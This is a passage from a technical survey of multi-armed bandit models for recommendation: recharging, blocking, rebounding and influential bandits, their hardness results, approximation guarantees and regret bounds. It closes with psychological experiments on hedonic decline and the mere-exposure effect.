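The evidence of hardness was conditional for the pinwheel problem and for the blocking and concave models that rest on it. In an unpublished manuscript, Jacobs and Longo (2014) ruled out a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, one that is fast as long as the deadlines are small numbers. They assumed that no randomised algorithm solves satisfiability in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly longer than polynomial time. (Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true.) Basu and colleagues based the hardness of blocking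 bandits on this result. Kobayashi and Lin (2025) ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm, assuming that no deterministic algorithm solves satisfiability in quasi-polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe both assumptions, but they are stronger than P ≠ NP, so a fast pinwheel algorithm would have been a great surprise without showing that P = NP.

Kleinberg and Mishra closed this gap in April 2026 by proving that the pinwheel problem is NP-hard. They began with the version in which each task must return at exact intervals, which was already known to be hard, and added filler tasks until the density reached 1. At that density, a task with deadline $a_i$ must return at intervals of exactly $a_i$, so the two versions coincide. Exponentially many tiny tasks would fit into any gaps, but listing them would take exponential time, so Kleinberg and Mishra constructed a polynomial number of tasks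 that fill the gaps wherever they fall. Their payoff formula then makes planning for recharging bandits NP-hard even under concavity.

In November 2026, Fotakis and colleagues showed that the general pinwheel problem is PSPACE-complete, a stronger result than NP-hardness. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no time limit. The added difficulty appears just below density 1, where tasks can drift from one cycle to the next. At density 1, every task keeps a fixed place in the timetable, so a list of starting positions is enough to check a proposed schedule. The conversion to recharging bandits uses only density 1, so it shows that planning for them is NP-hard but leaves open whether it is PSPACE-hard.

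All of these results concern the worst case as the number of arms grows. A planner with three songs can search every combination of delays, but with 20 songs and ten possible delays for each, there are up to $10^{20}$ combinations.

### What the greedy policy guarantees

Under concavity, the greedy policy earns at least half of the best possible long-run reward. Laforgue and colleagues credit this result to Kleinberg and Immorlica. The proof is a short comparison of the greedy policy with the best plan.

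Take a round in which the best plan plays a song at a delay of 8. If the greedy policy has not played that song in those eight rounds either, it could play the song now for at least the same reward, so whatever it plays earns at least as much. Otherwise it played the song in between, say three rounds ago. Under concavity, $p(5) + p(3)$ is at least $p(8)$. The greedy policy earned at least $p(5)$ from the play in between, and it earns at least $p(3)$ now because it could repeat the song.

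Each reward in the best plan is therefore at most the greedy policy's reward in the same round plus the rewards the greedy policy has earned from that song since the best plan last played it. Summing over all rounds counts each greedy reward at most twice, so the best plan earns at most twice as much as the greedy policy.

The loss can be smaller than that. In the two-song example from Cella and Cesa-Bianchi, the greedy policy repeats song A forever and gets about two thirds of the optimum if a rested song B is worth just under 0.5.

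Without concavity, the greedy policy has no such guarantee. In an example from Laforgue and colleagues, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 after at least one round of rest and a small reward $\varepsilon$ when repeated immediately, while arm 2 always gives 0. The greedy policy never lets arm 1 rest, because $\varepsilon$ is more than 0. Over 1,000 rounds with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, its total reward is about 11, while alternating the arms gives 500. With smaller $\varepsilon$ and more rounds, the ratio of the greedy total to the alternating total can be made arbitrarily close to 0. The comparison above fails because the total reward from two short rests, $\varepsilon + \varepsilon$, is less than the reward from one long rest.

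Recovery in blocking bandits isn't concave either, yet Basu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy, which plays the available arm with the highest immediate reward, earns at least $1 - 1/e$ of the optimum, about 63%. The policy can't pull a blocked arm early and reset its recovery for almost no reward. The guarantee doesn't hold for a policy that ranks available arms by reward divided by waiting time, though that may seem more careful. Suppose ten songs each give a reward of 1 and can return every ten rounds, while a filler track gives 0.12 and is always available. The songs score 0.1 each, so the policy always plays the filler and earns 0.12 a round, when cycling through the songs would earn 1.

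### Getting closer to the best plan

Kleinberg and Immorlica also gave an approximation scheme, an algorithm that comes within any chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the best long-run average. As Kleinberg and Mishra describe it, the scheme tries every repeating schedule, up to a certain length, for the few arms that need frequent pulls, and leaves some rounds empty. It then puts the rarely pulled arms into the empty rounds and drops the arms whose pull frequency falls in between. A rarely pulled arm waits so long between pulls that its exact place within the short cycle hardly changes its reward, so the scheme only has to leave enough empty rounds. It can drop arms because a recharging bandit has no deadlines, and neglecting an arm only loses some reward.

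The scheme mainly shows what is possible in principle. According to Simchi-Levi and colleagues, its running time is doubly exponential in $1/\varepsilon$. For example, $2^{2^{1/\varepsilon}}$ is 16 for $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and 65,536 for $\varepsilon = 1/4$, and it has more than 300 digits for $\varepsilon = 1/10$. The scheme also depends on concavity.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues were the first to guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum for arbitrary non-decreasing curves. Their plans pull each chosen arm at a fixed interval built from powers of 2. Intervals of 2, 4 and 8 rounds can be scheduled without collisions whenever the arms' combined pull rate doesn't exceed the number of pulls allowed per round. This avoids the pinwheel problem, but some arms are pulled more or less often than would be ideal. With one pull per round, the plan is guaranteed at least a quarter of the optimum.

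### Interleaving with random starting points

Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs*, raised the guarantee from a quarter to $1 - 1/e$ without assuming concavity. They first solve an easier problem that ignores collisions. Let $x_{i,\tau}$ be the fraction of rounds in which the learner pulls arm $i$ at delay $\tau$. The easier problem is to

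$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i,\tau} p_i(\tau)\, x_{i,\tau} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,\tau} x_{i,\tau} \le 1, \qquad \sum_{\tau} \tau\, x_{i,\tau} \le 1 \text{ for each arm } i.$$

The first limit allows one pull per round. Under the second, a pull at delay 4 uses up four rounds of that arm's time. Every real schedule obeys both limits, so the solution is worth at least as much as the best schedule. The problem is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

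The rest of the method turns this solution into a schedule:

1. Read off a target delay for each arm. The solution gives every arm it uses a single delay, with at most one exception. For that arm, the algorithm picks one of at most two delays at random or drops the arm.
2. Give each arm a random starting round. An arm with a target delay of 4 gets a turn in rounds 1, 5, 9 and so on, or 2, 6, 10 and so on, with each of the four options equally likely.
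3. In each round, pull the best arm among those whose turn it is. The others wait for their next turn.

An arm is never pulled again before its target delay has passed, and missing a turn only lengthens its rest. Each pull therefore yields at least the reward assumed in the linear program. The only loss comes from rounds in which too many arms are due and rounds in which none is.

Suppose $n$ equally good arms each have a turn every $n$ rounds. In a given round, each arm has a turn with probability $1/n$, independently of the others. The probability that no arm has a turn is $(1 - 1/n)^n$, which is at most $1/e$, or about 0.37. So at least one arm has a turn in at least 63% of rounds on average. Papadigenopoulos and colleagues prove that unequal arms do no worse.

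In the blocking example where arm 1 needs a round of rest, the target delays are 2 for arm 1 and 4 for arms 2 and 3. On average over the random starting points, the schedule earns about 0.58 a round, or 77% of the best plan's 0.75. An unlucky draw of starting points earns 0.375 a round, while a lucky one produces the best plan's cycle. A planner who knows the rewards could make many draws and keep the best.

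Collisions matter less when the learner can pull several arms per round, as the live-stream seller does, because a busy round can absorb more of the arms whose turn it is. Papadigenopoulos and colleagues compare the fractions of the optimum that the two methods guarantee:

| Arms pulled per round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals from powers of 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
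| Random starting points | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

### Learning the recovery curves

A learner that doesn't know the curves has to estimate a separate reward for each delay, and it can observe the reward after ten rounds of rest only by leaving the arm alone for ten rounds. The usual approach is to run a planning method on estimated curves. Simchi-Levi and colleagues achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ this way, and Papadigenopoulos and colleagues prove that their regret grows more slowly than $T$. Both measure regret against the same planning method run on the true curves, which may be far from optimal.

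Blocking makes learning easier because the learner has to play other arms while the best one is unavailable, and so learns about them without giving up the best arm's reward. Basu and colleagues call this free exploration, and they prove that a UCB learner's regret against the greedy policy grows only with the logarithm of $T$. They tested the method by simulating recommendations of 70 jokes, with rewards drawn from at least 15,000 real ratings per joke. But they picked the blocking times at random, so the experiment doesn't show how long people need before they want to hear a joke again.

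### Combining repetition and rest

None of the models so far track how many times in a row the learner has pulled an arm. Laforgue and colleagues extend them with last-switch-dependent bandits, in which an arm's reward depends on how long ago the learner last switched to it or away from it. An arm in state +3 has rested for three rounds, and an arm in state −2 has just been pulled twice in a row. From −2, another pull moves the arm to −3, and a round of rest moves it to +1.

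The reward must not rise as a run of pulls gets longer. Laforgue and colleagues let it vary with rest time along any bounded curve, including one that goes up and down, so the model can represent seasonal tastes, such as a preference for a certain playlist on Friday evenings.

Seasonal curves create a new way for the greedy policy to fail. In one experiment, arm 1 gives a reward of 0.95 if the learner replays it exactly three rounds later and nothing at any other delay. Arm 2 gives 0.96 after nine rounds, and three other arms always give 0.15. The greedy policy plays arm 1 every third round until round 9, when it chooses arm 2 because the reward is 0.01 higher. After that round, arm 1 gives nothing, so the greedy policy never returns to it and averages about 0.24 a round from then on. Playing arm 1 every third round would have averaged about 0.42.

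The learning algorithm of Laforgue and colleagues looks for the best block of $d$ pulls to repeat. The reward from the first pull of each arm in a block depends on what the learner played in the previous block, so the algorithm ignores those first rewards when it compares blocks. Repeating the best block earns at most about $K/d$ less per round than playing the best sequence. Longer blocks reduce this loss but are harder to learn, and choosing $d$ to balance the two gives regret of order $KT^{3/4}$.

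That is a guarantee against the best sequence overall, which is unusual in this literature, but it has two weaknesses. Choosing each block requires solving another NP-hard problem, for which Laforgue and colleagues use a heuristic. The constants are also large. With ten arms, a million rounds and blocks of 32 pulls, their bound is about 17 million, although the total reward can't exceed one million. The bound would become informative only after far more rounds than any listener would play.

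Foussoul and colleagues make planning manageable by assuming that more rest never lowers the reward. They schedule each arm in cycles, in which it rests for a while and then plays several times in a row. Suppose a song gives a reward of 1 after three rounds of rest and 0.5 when repeated once. Resting it for three rounds and then playing it twice earns 1.5 over five rounds. Their linear program chooses among such cycles instead of single delays, and a version of the random starting points turns the result into a schedule. The guarantee is almost the same $1 - 1/e$ as for recharging bandits, even though the model also includes fatigue from repetition. They conjecture that no fast algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction when more rest can also lower the reward.

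The model still has a short memory. As soon as the learner plays something else, the state returns to +1, whether the arm had been played once or ten times in a row. A listener who has heard a song ten times this morning, with one different track after each play, counts as no more tired of it than someone who has heard it once.

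## Rebounding bandits: satiation as a hidden state

A model that tells these two listeners apart has to add up exposure over time. In a rebounding bandit, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, each arm has a satiation level that rises with every pull and fades as time passes. For each arm,

$$s(t) = \gamma\,\bigl(s(t-1) + u(t-1)\bigr) + z(t-1), \qquad \text{reward}(t) = b - \lambda\, s(t).$$

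Here $u(t-1)$ is 1 if the learner pulled the arm in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The retention factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, is the share of satiation that remains after one round. The base reward $b$ is the arm's reward at zero satiation, and the sensitivity $\lambda$ is the reward lost for each unit of satiation. The noise term $z$ stands for incidental influences on the listener's mood. Each arm has its own $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and $b$, and its satiation is zero until the first pull.

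With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no noise, the listener's satiation level for a song is 0.81 after she has heard it once, followed by one other track. After ten plays, each followed by one other track, the level is about 3.7.

Retention and sensitivity affect the reward in different ways. A song with $\lambda = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ loses 1.5 after one play and never loses more than 3, however often it is repeated. A song with $\lambda = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 0.8$ loses only 1.2 after one play but up to 6 with endless repetition, because its satiation fades more slowly. The reward can fall below zero. A negative reward makes sense if one of the arms is recommending nothing, with a base reward of 0, because the song is then worse than no song.

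The service never observes satiation directly. It learns how tired the listener is of a song only by playing it.

### Two examples with four rounds

Both examples use two songs with $\gamma = 0.5$, $\lambda = 1$ and no noise. In the first, both songs have a base reward of 1. In the second, song 1 has a base reward of 1 and song 2 has a base reward of 1.875.

| Base rewards | Order of songs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
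|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.875 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| 1 and 1.875 | 2, 2, 2, 2 (greedy) | 1.875 | 1.375 | 1.125 | 1 | 5.375 |
| 1 and 1.875 | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 1.875 | 1.375 | 1 | 1.5 | 5.75 |

When the songs are identical, alternating them earns almost twice as much as repeating one. In the second example, which follows one from Liu and colleagues, the greedy policy keeps playing song 2 because its reward stays above 1 until the last round, when the songs tie. Playing song 1 in round 3 earns 0.125 less in that round, but resting song 2 raises its last reward by 0.5.

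Each play of a song lowers the reward from every later play of the same song by $\lambda\gamma^g$, where $g$ is the number of rounds from one to the other. The total reward is the sum of the base rewards minus these reductions. In the order 2, 2, 1, 2, the three pairs of plays of song 2 are one, two and three rounds apart, so the reductions are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The order 2, 1, 2, 2 has the same gaps and earns the same total.

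### Why cycling is best for identical songs

If all $K$ songs share the same $b$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, every plan has the same total base reward, so the best plan is the one with the smallest total penalty for repeating songs. Liu and colleagues prove that cycling through all the songs in a fixed order is optimal for any horizon. The greedy policy does this because the listener is always least tired of the song she heard longest ago.

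Their proof exchanges neighbouring plays. Suppose a plan departs from the greedy policy, and in the last round where it does so, it plays song X although the listener is less tired of song Y. It then plays Y in the next round. Swapping the two plays raises the reward from those rounds by $\lambda(1-\gamma)$ times the difference between the songs' satiation levels. The swap also gives Y one more round to recover before later plays, and X one fewer. This helps if the rest of the plan plays Y more often than X, and where it plays X more often, the proof exchanges the two songs there as well. The total reward rises in every case, so the original plan wasn't optimal.

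The result also solves a case of Max K-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into $K$ groups so that the edges between groups have the greatest total weight. Here each round is a vertex, and an edge of weight $\lambda\gamma^g$ joins every two rounds that are $g$ apart. Assigning songs to rounds divides the vertices into $K$ groups, and the edges between groups represent the satiation that the plan avoids. Max K-Cut is NP-hard in general, but cycling through the songs solves it exactly for this graph.

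A service that knows its songs are alike can therefore plan perfectly without estimating $\gamma$, $\lambda$ or $b$. Liu and colleagues also connect the result to variety seeking, shoppers' tendency to switch brands in ways that price, design and promotion don't explain. In this model, a person who always picks what she would enjoy most at the moment rotates among similar products. Experiments would be needed to test whether people satiate in this way.

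### Planning a few rounds ahead

In most catalogues, people recover from some items faster than others. In Liu and colleagues' example, a person can enjoy tacos on consecutive days but needs time to recover from a trip to the steakhouse. With such items, finding the best sequence means solving an integer program, an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each item in each round. Even without noise, the number of possible satiation states grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

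Liu and colleagues propose the $w$-lookahead policy as a compromise between the greedy policy ($w = 1$) and the best plan for all $T$ pulls ($w = T$). It finds the sequence of $w$ pulls with the highest total reward given the current satiation levels, plays all of them, and then plans the next $w$.

In the second four-round example, a window of two rounds is enough for the policy to find the best order, 2, 2, 1, 2. In the first window, it plays song 2 twice, which earns 3.25. In the second, it plays song 1 and then song 2, which earns 2.5, compared with 2.125 for two more plays of song 2.

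The policy can still lose reward because it takes no account of the satiation that each window leaves behind. Using the largest $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ of any arm, Liu and colleagues prove that the total loss is at most

$$\frac{\lambda\gamma\,(1-\gamma^{T-w})}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\left\lceil \frac{T}{w} \right\rceil.$$

The proof replaces the best plan with the lookahead plan one window at a time. Within that window, the lookahead plan earns at least as much reward. Rewards in later rounds can be lower because the satiation levels at the start of those rounds are different, but the difference is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ each round. Each replacement therefore lowers the total reward by at most $\lambda\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$.

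With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the bound is 2 per window, or 0.2 per round for windows of ten rounds. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 90 per window, or 9 per round. Satiation can never reduce a reward by more than 9 in that case, so the bound is uninformative for ten-round windows. It is useful only when the window is long compared with the time satiation takes to fade.

Liu and colleagues tested the policy in a simulation with five arms. The last column of the table gives the reward each arm would settle at if the learner repeated it forever.

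| Arm | Base reward $b$ | Retention $\gamma$ | Sensitivity $\lambda$ | Reward under endless repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | −2.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |

For 30 rounds, a commercial solver took 1,610 seconds to find the best plan. Lookahead plans with windows of 1 to 15 rounds took under 2 seconds each and earned a similar total. For 100 rounds, the solver hadn't finished after 24 hours. Its best plan by then earned 491.3, and the optimum could be as high as 555.3. The lookahead plans took at most 40 seconds and earned about as much as the solver's plan. These results come from one invented set of arms, so they show that short windows can work well but not how often they do.

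### Explore-Estimate-Plan

A learner that doesn't know the parameters can estimate them from how quickly rewards fall. The first reward from an arm is exactly $b$, because satiation is still zero and the model adds noise only to the satiation level. After that, the drop below $b$ equals $\lambda s$. If the learner pulls the same arm repeatedly, each drop is $\gamma$ times the previous one plus $\lambda\gamma$, apart from noise. For a song with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the drops are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, each after the first being half the previous one plus 0.5. A straight line through the pairs of consecutive drops has slope $\gamma$ and intercept $\lambda\gamma$.

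The algorithm of Liu and colleagues, Explore-Estimate-Plan, has three stages:

1. Pull each arm about $T^{2/3}/K$ times in a row.
2. Fit the line for each arm by least squares to estimate $\gamma$ and $\lambda$.
3. Use the $w$-lookahead policy with these estimates for the remaining rounds.

The algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{K}\,T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor, once $T$ is large enough. The exploration stage adds about $T^{2/3}$ to the regret. It leaves errors of order $\sqrt{K}\,T^{-1/3}$ in the estimates, and these errors add about $\sqrt{K}\,T^{2/3}$ over the remaining rounds. In simulations with 60 to 400 rounds, regret grew at close to this rate.

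With five songs and a million rounds, the algorithm would explore by playing each song 2,000 times in a row, which would be hard on a real listener. Liu and colleagues show that the learner can cycle through the songs instead, with the same order of regret, as long as the plays of each song are evenly spaced. Exploration is kept separate because the proof for the least-squares estimates relies on this even spacing, and the gaps become irregular once the learner starts choosing songs for their reward. Liu and colleagues leave open whether another method could improve on $T^{2/3}$ regret.

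### The benchmark behind the bound

The $T^{2/3}$ bound is on $w$-step lookahead regret, which divides the horizon into windows of $w$ rounds and compares the learner's reward in each window with that of the best fixed sequence of $w$ pulls. Both start each window from the satiation that the learner's earlier choices produced. For example, if the learner has overplayed a listener's favourite song, the best sequence is also chosen for a listener who is tired of that song.

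With $w = 1$, this is the common definition of regret that keeps the learner's actual history, and the greedy policy always has zero regret. With $w = 2$, the greedy policy has positive regret in the second four-round example, because playing 1 and then 2 in the last two rounds would have earned 0.375 more.

The weakness matters less as the window grows. By the reasoning behind the lookahead bound, starting a window from the learner's satiation instead of the best plan's changes the result by at most about $\lambda\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. Windows of about $T^{1/3}$ rounds therefore add only about $T^{2/3}$ to the regret against the best sequence for the whole horizon. Over a million rounds, that means planning 100 rounds at a time, and the exact solver failed to finish in a day at that length. Five-round windows are fast to plan, but the gap between the two benchmarks can then grow in proportion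 to $T$.

Both benchmarks also consist of sequences fixed in advance. When satiation is noisy, a policy that reacts to each reward can do better, for example by bringing a song back early if the listener is less tired of it than expected. Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee against the best such policy, assuming a perfect planner is available. With estimates from $n$ recorded listening histories per arm, their bound on the loss is of order $T^2/\sqrt{n}$, so it is informative only when $n$ is well above $T^2$.

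### When one arm wears out another

In a rebounding bandit, each arm's satiation depends only on its own pulls. Liu and colleagues point out that this is a limitation, since a diner who has eaten too often at one pizzeria probably doesn't want pizza from another either.

Sato and Ito (2025), in *Influential Bandits*, let every pull change the value of every arm. They work with losses, so lower is better. An interaction matrix $A$ records the effects, and after the learner pulls arm $i$, the loss of each arm $j$ changes by $A_{ij}$:

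$$\ell_j(t+1) = \ell_j(t) + A_{ij}.$$

Playing one arm increases the loss of another if the entry is positive and reduces it if the entry is negative. Suppose that horror films and comedies both start with a loss of 1, and that each film raises the loss of later films in its own genre by 1 and lowers that of films in the other genre by 0.5. Four horror films in a row have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 10 in total. Two films of each genre have a total loss of 4.

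That total is the same in any order. Sato and Ito assume that the matrix is symmetric, so each pair of pulls adds the same amount whichever comes first and however far apart they are. If the viewer watches both horror films first, she enjoys the second one less, but she enjoys the comedies that follow more by the same amount. The model can therefore determine the best mix of films but not how to space them. The effects of past pulls don't fade with time either, so an arm recovers only when the learner pulls other arms that refresh it.

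Standard UCB methods do badly here, even without noise. In an example from Sato and Ito, both arms start with a loss of 1. Pulling arm 1 raises both losses by 1, while pulling arm 2 raises the loss of arm 1 by 1 and its own by 2. The best plan is to always pull arm 1. But while a UCB learner pulls arm 1, it observes only that arm's loss rising. Its average for arm 2 comes from earlier rounds, when the loss was lower, so arm 2 soon looks better and the learner pulls it again.

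If the learner pulls arm 2 $n$ times in total, its regret is $n(n-1)/2$. Sato and Ito prove that $n$ is at least of order $T/\log T$, so the regret grows nearly as fast as $T^2$. Losses in this model can grow in proportion to $T$, so this is close to the worst possible regret.

Their own algorithm is simpler. It assumes that every entry of the matrix has absolute value at most 1, so an arm's loss can fall by at most 1 per round. From each arm's last observed loss, it subtracts the number of rounds since that observation, then pulls the arm with the lowest result. It never relies on an old average, and it returns to neglected arms often enough to detect changes. Its regret is at most of order $KT\log T$.

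No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The learner has to choose its first pull blindly, and Sato and Ito construct a problem in which a wrong first pull adds about 0.25 to the loss of every later round. The regret is then at least $T/4$ whatever the learner does afterwards. As in the example from Arora and colleagues, the first pull can't be undone.

In simulations on 100 random problems with three arms, the new algorithm's regret grew roughly in proportion to $T$, while the standard method's grew much faster. But the standard method did better for horizons under about 1,000 rounds, which is a large number of film recommendations for one person. The new algorithm did worse over these shorter horizons because it assumes that every neglected arm may be improving as fast as possible.

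Sato and Ito also fitted the model to the ratings of 73 very active users of MovieLens, a film-rating website, with 20 genres as the arms. In the fitted matrix, horror films on average lowered the ratings of later horror films, and comedies raised them. The model predicted each user's last rating only slightly better than a fixed average per genre did, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

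The fit also suggested that some users like a genre more as they watch more of it. The theory excludes this by requiring the matrix to be positive semi-definite, which roughly means that using any mixture of arms more cannot make it more attractive overall. Without that requirement, even planning is NP-hard.

### Latent linear dynamics

Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, allow both cross-effects between items and effects that fade with time. This is the model behind the work of Hwang and colleagues. A list of numbers $u_t$ describes the features of each recommendation, such as its tempo or genre, and another list $x_t$ describes the listener's hidden state:

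$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{reward}_t = u_t^\top C x_t + \text{noise}.$$

The matrix $B$ determines how a recommendation changes the state, $A$ determines how the state carries over to the next round, and $C$ determines how well each feature suits each state. Unlike the satiation levels of a rebounding bandit, the parts of this state can affect one another, and a single recommendation can change several of them.

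The same equations can describe either boredom or a taste that grows with exposure, depending on the sign of $C$. Suppose each track has one feature, calm ($+1$) or loud ($-1$), and the state is a single number that starts at 0. In each round, the state halves and then moves by $+1$ or $-1$ according to the track. If $C = -1$, the listener wants a change from what she has been hearing, so four calm tracks earn −4.25 in total, while alternating calm and loud earns 2.25. If $C = +1$, her taste grows with exposure, and the totals are 4.25 and −2.25.

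As in the earlier models, the expected total reward is a sum over pairs of rounds. A recommendation affects the reward of another made $g$ rounds later through the matrix $CA^{g-1}B$. A planner needs only these products, so it does not have to estimate $A$, $B$ and $C$ separately, which may be impossible from rewards alone.

Choi and colleagues estimate the products by making random recommendations for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds and fitting the rewards to pairs of current and past features. They then commit to one plan for the remaining rounds. Finding the best plan is NP-hard because it includes the problem of splitting a graph into two groups with as much weight as possible between them. They therefore approximately solve an easier problem and round the answer to a valid plan. For horizons of 5 to 16 rounds, short enough to check every sequence, the rounded plans came very close to the best.

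The regret of this method is of order $T^{2/3}$ because it learns nothing after the exploration stage and gives little thought to reward during it. Hwang and colleagues reduce the rate to $\sqrt{T}$ by learning and earning in the same rounds. Their method works with blocks of recommendations:

1. Choose a memory length $m$ long enough that older recommendations hardly matter. It grows only with the logarithm of $T$.
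2. Divide the horizon into blocks. The first $m$ rounds of each block are a warm-up, and the algorithm learns only from the rounds after them.
3. Before each block, compute an optimistic estimate of the reward for every possible block, and play the one with the highest estimate.
4. Update the estimates with the new rewards and repeat.

After the warm-up, almost everything that affects a reward happened within the same block. The expected reward of a block is then nearly a linear function of the unknown products, so a UCB method for linear problems can treat each block as one arm. Repeating the best block earns almost as much as the best sequence for the whole horizon. The difference comes mainly from the warm-up rounds, so longer blocks reduce it but make the algorithm slower to update.

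$m$ is larger when the state fades more slowly. Over a million rounds, it is about 10 if the effect of a recommendation halves each round and about 135 if the effect shrinks by 5% a round. In simulations with three features, the block method collected reward faster than the method of Choi and colleagues, and its advantage was larger when the state faded slowly.

The improved rate applies to the model of Choi and colleagues, and Explore-Estimate-Plan's bound for rebounding bandits is a separate result. The improved bound also grows with the number of features $p$, through a term of order $p^2\sqrt{T}$. With 100 features, even ignoring constants, this term exceeds $T$ until the horizon passes 100 million rounds. The proof assumes that the algorithm can find the exact block with the highest optimistic estimate. Hwang and colleagues suggest approximate search in practice, but their guarantee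 doesn't cover it.

As with rebounding bandits, a service that adapted to the listener's reactions could do better than the best sequence fixed in advance. Choi and colleagues expect adaptive plans to be hard to find, because in a related control problem the best response is not a linear function of the estimated state.

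## What experiments show about satiation in people

The models described so far assume that enjoyment falls with use, recovers with rest, or both. Psychologists and marketing researchers were measuring these changes long before bandit models included them, and they call the fall in enjoyment with repetition hedonic decline. Galak and Redden (2018) reviewed this research in *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline* and concluded that repeated exposure typically makes people enjoy something less. They group the causes into feedback from the body, changes in perception, and self-reflection, in which people notice how often they have already had something.

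### How fast enjoyment falls, and what breaks do

In a typical experiment, people see or hear the same thing for a while and rate it several times. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) compares how much ratings fell in four such experiments. Nelson and Meyvis (2008) played songs, and Yang and Galak (2015) showed pictures from an image search. Chugani, Irwin and Redden (2015) showed paintings in *Happily Ever After*, and Chugani and Irwin (2020) had students choose a sticker and attach it to an everyday object in *All eyes on you*.

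| Item | Exposure | Fall on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Song | From 10 seconds into the song to one minute | 15 |
| Painting | Three viewings of 15 seconds | About 12 |
| Picture from an image search | Six viewings of 10 seconds | 1.75 to 7.75 |
| Sticker | Three days | 4.5 |

The first three falls happened within about a minute of exposure. The song lost its 15 points during a single play, which a bandit would count as one pull, so this result gives little idea of how much people would enjoy a second play.

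Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*, tested repeated plays and also varied the time between them. Their 106 participants picked their favourite songs from a list of 21. Some then heard their top choice nine times and rated it after each play, either back to back or with a one-minute gap. Back to back, ratings fell by about 3 points per play, or 24 over the nine plays. With the gaps they fell by about 0.6 points per play, too little to distinguish from no fall at all. (Galak and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a standardised slope can't be steeper than −1, so they are presumably in points.)

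Spacing therefore affected how much people enjoyed these songs, an effect that a rotting bandit can't represent. The gap also changed which playlist people enjoyed more. When songs played back to back, participants who heard a mix of their three favourites enjoyed the session more than those who heard a single favourite nine times. With one-minute gaps, those who heard the single favourite enjoyed it more. Similarly, in a recharging bandit, switching away from the best arm increases total reward only when that arm hasn't recovered.

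Television gives similar results. Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009), in *Enhancing the Television‐Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, found that advertising breaks made programmes more enjoyable, although viewers preferred to watch without them. The breaks didn't increase enjoyment when viewers weren't tiring of the programme, or among people who adapt less.

People also tire at different speeds. In *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (2022), Galak, Kim and Redden describe three patterns: no decline, steady decline and a rapid early drop. A person's pattern for one item helps predict their pattern for another, or for the same item later. The learner in a rebounding bandit estimates satiation separately for each song, but if the speed depends partly on the listener, the learner could infer a good deal about the other songs from a few.

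### Liking that rises with exposure

Many studies have also examined the opposite effect, in which people come to like something more simply because they have encountered it before. Zajonc described this mere-exposure effect in 1968. According to Curmei and colleagues, a 1989 review by Bornstein covered about 200 studies. Much of this research uses material that means nothing to the participants, such as Japanese characters for people who don't read Japanese, so it is a weak guide to how people respond to songs or films.

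Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield (2013) ran an experiment that comes closer to a recommender system, repeatedly showing people pictures of invented but plausible products in different proportions. Each extra exposure raised the rated attractiveness of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, which is about the same share of the scale as the favourite songs lost with each back-to-back play. When the pictures drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain shrank to 0.03 points.

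Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, cites a study by Kahneman and Snell in which people ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week. They expected to like it less and less, but came to like it more.

The two results probably differ because the song experiment used favourites, which have little left to gain from familiarity, while the yogurt was new. Redden treats rising liking as an exception and holds that nearly everyone tires of nearly everything with enough repetition. Even if that is right, it may be a poor guide for a service that introduces people to unfamiliar music, because it doesn't cover the first few plays.

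So the assumption that every item's reward declines from the first pull is doubtful. The assumption matters most for the rotting algorithms, FEWA and RAW-UCB, which might never play a new song a second time, even if the listener would come to like it after four plays. Formal models of mere exposure drop this assumption and have each exposure move a person's tastes towards what she has just seen.

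### What counts as the same item

Most of the models also make an arm's reward depend only on that arm's own pulls. Food researchers have a standard experiment that can test this, in which people taste several foods, eat one until they choose to stop, and then taste all of them again. Redden reports that liking falls much more for the food they ate than for the others, which is roughly what the models would predict. But the extra fall extends to foods with the same flavour, texture, shape or smell.

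A fixed table of spillovers, like the interaction matrix of Sato and Ito, could represent that. It would be less able to represent the result of Redden's 2008 experiment, in which everyone ate the same assortment of jellybeans. Some people saw labels with the specific flavour, such as cherry or lemon, and others saw labels that just said "jellybean". The people who saw specific flavours tired of the jellybeans less quickly. How much consuming one item makes people tire of another therefore depends partly on how they group the items, and a service can influence that grouping by how it labels its catalogue.

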